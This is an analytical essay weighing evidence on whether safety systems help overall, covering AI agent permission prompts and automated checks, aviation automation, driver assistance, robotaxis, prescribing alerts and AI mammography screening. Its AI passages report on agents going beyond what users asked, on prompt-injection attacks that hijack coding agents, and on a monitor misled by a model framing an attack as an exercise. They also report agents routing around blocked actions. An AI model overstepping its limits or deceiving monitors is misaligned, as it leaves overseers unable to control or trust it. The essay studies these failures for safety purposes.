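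In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a smaller simulation with people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised an assistant through a day of email and travel, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

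| Who decided | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automated check, on the same commands | 89% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.6% |
| Yan's participants, using rules they had set in advance | 39.6% |

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers partly because they saw only 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even 17% is far below the 59.6% for Yan's participants, so session length can't be the whole explanation. Yan also described each action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants reason to stay alert.

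Neither group had anything of its own at stake, so developers protecting their own work might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

The participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Those who used rules felt about as much in control as the others, although they stopped fewer of these actions. This is more direct evidence of false assurance than Green's survey of policies, but it comes from only 113 people, and Yan did not assign all of them at random.

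Developers' accounts suggest why approval prompts fail. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not help much. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe giving up on reviewing agents' activity because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

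Some permission prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what would happen. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains.

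Bianchi and colleagues could still be right about a screen that appears rarely and contains a question people can answer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read them, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

An automated check can reduce how often an agent prompts its user. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 commands are dangerous. If the check flags 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, the user sees about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 9 of the 49 are for dangerous commands. But about one dangerous command goes through without anybody seeing it.

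### Why developers add layers

The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how such a check works. One part scans what the agent reads, such as web pages, for hidden instructions that could hijack it. Another judges the agent's commands before they run. It sees the commands and the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. This avoids the weakness of the transcript monitor that relied on Mythos 5's description of an attack as part of an exercise. Training a model against visible signs of misconduct can hide a problem instead of removing it.

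Developers use several layers of safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. This helps less if the layers can fail for the same reason. The best evidence of how much a layer helps comes from turning it off. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried to hijack coding agents in 72 scenarios, ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded without automatic review and 5.8% with it, a reduction of about 70%.

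With Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without the extra layer and none with it. The models provided nearly all of the protection in that test, leaving the layer very few attacks to stop. Deliberate misuse is a different problem because the user is the attacker. The RefusalBench control prompts show that some models reliably refuse openly harmful requests, but not how they respond to disguised ones.

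Anthropic's check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic therefore says the check should not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

A safeguard that wrongly blocks an action seems to do less harm than a missing safeguard, because the agent usually finds another way. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

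### Whether safeguards encourage riskier use

Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* argues that safe-looking models are dangerous because people trust them. When a company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, developers supposedly take this as permission to leave out other security controls. The essay gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible, since a software company in a hurry has as much reason to take extra risks as the Munich taxi drivers did.

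The available measurements concern a slightly different problem. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users probably took more risk because the safeguard annoyed them, not because it made them feel safe. A less intrusive safeguard could reduce that kind of risk.

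A better safeguard may also lead people to give agents more freedom. Wu and colleagues asked in a survey what would justify giving agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers involved making agents' actions limited, visible or reversible. Anthropic promotes its automated check partly as a way to leave agents running for longer, and says that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes.

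The extra use would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the check to miss as many as the testers did. If reviewers were as careful as Yan's participants, who missed about 40%, less than four times as many attempts would cancel the benefit. These are rough comparisons, because the tests used different tasks and some missed commands do much more harm than others.

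Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is some evidence against full compensation, but users chose their own mode, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Whether safeguards make the public safer depends on what the company would have done without them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose such safeguards stop 90% of the harm. If a company would have released the model anyway, the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. If it would have held the model back, releasing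 it with safeguards adds the remaining 10%. The safeguards are equally effective in both cases, so testing them can't show whether they made the public safer.

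## Whether safety systems do more good than harm overall

When a terrain warning makes a crew climb in time, the flight lands normally and usually nobody investigates. If a safety system injures someone, there may be an inquiry lasting years. To judge whether safety systems do more good than harm overall, we need to compare the total number of people harmed with them to the number who would have been harmed without them.

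Suppose 200 people a year would die without some device. It prevents 100 of those deaths and causes 10 others, so 110 people die. Investigators who examine all 110 deaths will trace 10 of them to the device. They won't find the 100 people it saved, most of whom don't know they were in danger. Counting only accidents therefore makes the device look harmful, even though it reduces deaths by 90 a year.

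The number of deaths that would have occurred without the device is always an estimate, based on years, vehicles or hospitals that didn't have it. The estimate's accuracy depends on how else those differed from the ones that did.

### Airliners by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into generations by their technology. The third generation, from 1980, brought electronic displays, computerised navigation and terrain warnings. The fourth, from 1988, added flight computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Over the ten years to 2025, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04.

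Because both generations flew in the same decade, general improvements in air traffic control or training can't explain the gap. The main confounder is the airline, since airlines that buy the newest aircraft may also spend more on maintenance and crews. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

The third generation's rate includes the two 737 MAX crashes, but they explain little of the difference between the generations. At roughly 14 million flights a year, a rate of 0.14 per million flights means about 20 fatal accidents in the decade. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate to about 0.05 at most.

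The fourth generation's computers provide the kind of protection that caused the dive on Qantas flight 72. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, this generation has had 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the third. That category leaves out accidents due mainly to a failed system, including one with a faulty design, so a crash caused by the protection itself might not appear in it. The overall rate does include such crashes. If the newer technology explained the whole gap in that rate, 0.10 fatal accidents per million flights, it would prevent about two a year on the 21 million flights these aircraft now make. Even if the protection accounted for only a tenth of the gap, it would prevent one every five years. That benefit is large compared with the harm from the Qantas dive, a very rare event that killed nobody.

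The evidence on terrain warnings is harder to interpret. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in third-generation aircraft than in second-generation ones. But the third generation also had better navigation displays, and most of its flights took place in later decades. Training crews to communicate and catch each other's mistakes also became standard during the 1980s.

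When airlines introduce a safety device and training together, it is easy to credit the device with the training's benefits. Suppose accidents then fall from 100 to 40, but training alone would have reduced them to 60. The device accounts for only 20 of the 60 fewer accidents. Measuring its effect requires a comparison group that got the training without the device.

Airbus gives no such figure for collision warnings, because mid-air collisions are not among its main accident categories. The figure would be hard to produce. A pilot who climbs on the advice of TCAS may have avoided a collision, but most aircraft that pass too close would have missed each other anyway. The number of collisions TCAS has prevented is therefore an estimate, unlike the number of deaths at Überlingen.

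### Skids and rear-end crashes

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Its measured benefit depends on which crashes researchers count. The table compares estimates from *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue*, by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, with estimates from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

| Reduction in | IIHS | NHTSA |
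|---|---|---|
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | About 50% | 38% for cars, 56% for SUVs |
| Fatal crashes with several vehicles | 20% | No estimate here |
| All fatal crashes (older study) | No estimate here | 14% for cars (not significant), 28% for light trucks and vans |

These results are compatible, because a device that prevents half of fatal skids will prevent a smaller share of all fatal crashes. But quoting only the first row may give the impression that stability control halves road deaths.

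The main confounder is that cars with stability control may differ from other cars in other ways. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk*, which reproduces an IIHS announcement, notes that the other early studies did not control for such differences. In a later comparison of similar vehicles, NHTSA found that those with the system were 51.6% less likely to have a single-vehicle rollover. It also estimates that stability control saved more than 7,000 lives between 2011 and 2015, though the accuracy of that total depends on the effectiveness estimates used to calculate it. Still, the agreement between an insurers' institute and a regulator makes a large benefit very likely. Drivers rarely notice the system working, so they have little reason to take more risk because of it.

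In *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), the non-profit research organisation MITRE linked vehicle data supplied by carmakers to police reports from 16 US states. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Some of the difference could have other causes, because buyers who get the system may drive more carefully or their cars may have other safety features.

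Crashes of this type make up about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them would prevent roughly one crash in eight. A full account would also subtract crashes in which a car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind runs into it.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

Robotaxis are a transport service rather than a safety system, but their record is among the best evidence of what AI does on public roads. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

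Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the 68% reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. It is also uncertain which crashes should count. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore judged, case by case, which robotaxi crashes a person would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes in which any company's automation was driving. A stricter or looser judgement would have changed the result.

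Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, close to the 81% that IIHS found with less data. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also compares its new, well-equipped cars with all human-driven vehicles, including old ones and those with drunk drivers. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, however, because in a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

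Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for anyone to say much about their effect on deaths. The US road death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths in the distance Waymo has driven.

Cheap robotaxis might also lead people to travel more. If Waymo's crash rate is 18% of the human rate, replacing a human-driven mile removes 82% of that mile's crash risk, and each extra robotaxi mile adds back 18%. People would have to travel about four and a half extra miles for every mile replaced to cancel the benefit. Waymo therefore understates its case when it argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes.

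These results apply to one company. Robotaxi operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate. Firms with a good record have more reason to publish it, so Waymo's record may be better than the industry's.

### Better prescriptions, uncertain effects on patients

Hospitals know more about how software affects prescriptions than how it affects patients' health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them. Only about ten reported patient outcomes, and seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care.

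Prescribing improved in 8 of 13 randomised trials (62%), compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%). Most of those 56 studies compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced alerts, so other changes may explain their results, as in Pittsburgh. Only 12 of the 56 accounted for the time of year.

Measuring errors instead of harm can make a dangerous system look successful. The eight trials counted as favourable include the Philadelphia test of a nearly absolute block, even though the review board stopped that test because of delays in treatment.

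Research on complete ordering systems shows a similar pattern. *How to Prevent or Reduce Prescribing Errors* (de Araújo, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) found 18 systematic reviews that support using electronic systems to reduce errors, though some studies found that complex ordering systems added errors. The evidence of benefit is weaker for patient injuries than for medication errors. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) cites a review in which 23 of 25 studies found fewer medication errors, but only 4 of 7 found fewer injuries from drugs.

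Al-Dorzi and colleagues compared deaths in an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh among 1,638 patients before computerised ordering and 898 after it. The adjusted odds of dying in the unit were almost unchanged (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3). This makes an increase like the one in Pittsburgh very unlikely there, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It could reliably detect an improvement only if mortality fell from 23.4% to below 19%, and prescribing errors may not cause that many deaths.

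The hospital also trained its staff and prepared standard order sets, so the result reflects the combined effect of the software and these measures. Good preparation may have masked some harm caused by the software, just as it can account for some of the benefit seen elsewhere. Together with the results from the three children's hospitals, where mortality changed in different directions, this suggests that ordering software reduces errors but its effect on deaths is still unclear.

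### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial randomly assigned patients and measured a health outcome. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious findings and sorted mammograms by risk to decide whether one or two radiologists should read them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

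| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% is the trial's best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, which is what the researchers designed it to test. This is useful in itself, because radiologists are scarce and AI cut their reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

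The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful reading. If screening finds *D* cancers and misses *I* that appear later, then

sensitivity = *D* / (*D* + *I*).

The published rates imply that *D* was about 339 with AI and 262 without, and that *I* was about 82 with AI and 93 without. If *I* had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Finding cancers early may save some women's lives, but some of the cancers found may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

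Random assignment removes the usual confounders, though the results may not hold with other software or less experienced radiologists. They are still reassuring about automation bias, because screening did not get noticeably worse in a trial where the software made errors at its ordinary rate, unlike in the experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions.

### When the benefits and harms fall on different people

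Even a reliable total can hide who gains and who loses. Return to the device that prevents 100 deaths and causes 10, and suppose that it is fitted to cars:

| Deaths per year | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 200 | 100 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 220 | 130 |

The device saves 90 lives on balance, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Someone who counts only averages will miss this.

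If the 10 deaths had also been among people in cars, the case for the device would be simpler. Different individuals would die, but everyone in a car would face a lower risk than before and would have good reason to accept the device. Pedestrians have no such reason, unless they also spend enough time in cars. This is a strong reason to redesign the device and to give pedestrians a say in whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though it doesn't mean that society should give up 90 lives a year to leave pedestrians' risk unchanged.

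Data for separate groups can show whether a system that does more good than harm overall leaves some people worse off. In MITRE's study, emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by 9%, so they benefit less than drivers but are not worse off on this measure. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a larger reduction than for injury crashes overall.

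AI can also shift harm onto people far from where it is used. *The AI Safety Paradox* (February 2026) is a literature review of 333 sources by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. (The essay of the same title about chatbots that look safe is a separate work.) Coldicutt and colleagues conclude that measurable safety improvements often come with new harms, which may fall on other people. For example, AI cameras can protect workers at a dangerous site, while poorly paid workers in another country label the system's training images. Robots can take over hazardous tasks, but studies in China, the United States and Germany link exposure to robots with depression and substance abuse.

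The review is good evidence that such harms exist and that an ordinary safety assessment may overlook them. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because a collection of documented problems doesn't give a rate. The robot studies report correlations, so workers may be depressed because their industry is declining rather than because of the robots. Some of the harms, such as a data centre's use of scarce drinking water, come from AI in general and would be much the same if the AI wrote advertisements. These harms matter when deciding whether to build the system, but they don't show that protection itself is dangerous.

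Coldicutt and colleagues also point out that slow harms are harder to measure than immediate safety gains. An employer can count injuries within a year, but a decline in workers' mental health may take much longer to appear. An early tally of benefits and harms may therefore be too favourable, even if everyone who produced it was honest.

### How far the record applies to AI safeguards

Some AI safeguards, such as a check that stops a coding agent from deleting files by mistake, resemble automatic brakes because the danger is common and the damage usually shows up quickly. A company could randomly turn the check on for some users, as the Swedish researchers did with AI screening, and measure how much work people in each group lose. That would be better than counting blocked commands, many of which would have done no harm. For safeguards like this, the record of automatic brakes and stability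 control is encouraging.

Aviation's safety record is harder to apply to AI because aircraft designs change slowly. Once regulators certify a design, airlines fly it for decades. The flaw behind the Qantas dive went unnoticed for years, but the same system stayed in service long enough for its overall record to be informative. Airbus uses ten-year averages because accidents are too rare for a single year's figures to be reliable. AI developers may replace a model within months, and the new version can behave very differently, as Mythos 5's successor did in the simulated security exercises.

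Even Waymo's record mostly combines different versions of its software. At its current rate, Waymo would have about 10 crashes with injuries in 15 million miles. If a new version were twice as dangerous, about 20 crashes over that distance would be a fairly clear warning. But Waymo has had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in its driverless record, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for a very long time.

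Aviation also has decades of incident reporting, with published findings that other airlines and manufacturers can act on. But AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the airline association's concern that late investigations are holding back safety improvements. Road safety researchers have less information, and IIHS warns that US crash reporting isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. There is no comparable public count, across companies, of how many tasks AI agents perform and how many cause harm. AI built into trains or power plants may be easier to assess, because engineered systems receive much more scrutiny than consumer technology, as Coldicutt and colleagues note.

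Deliberate misuse is the hardest case. Unlike physical hazards such as terrain, attackers look for ways around a safeguard, so a filter that worked last year may fail against this year's methods. The break-even calculation also requires an estimate of how often the danger arises, and the worst attacks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, are too rare for anyone to have a reliable one. Developers can measure how often skilled testers get past a safeguard and how many legitimate researchers it turns away, but they can't measure how many attacks it has prevented.
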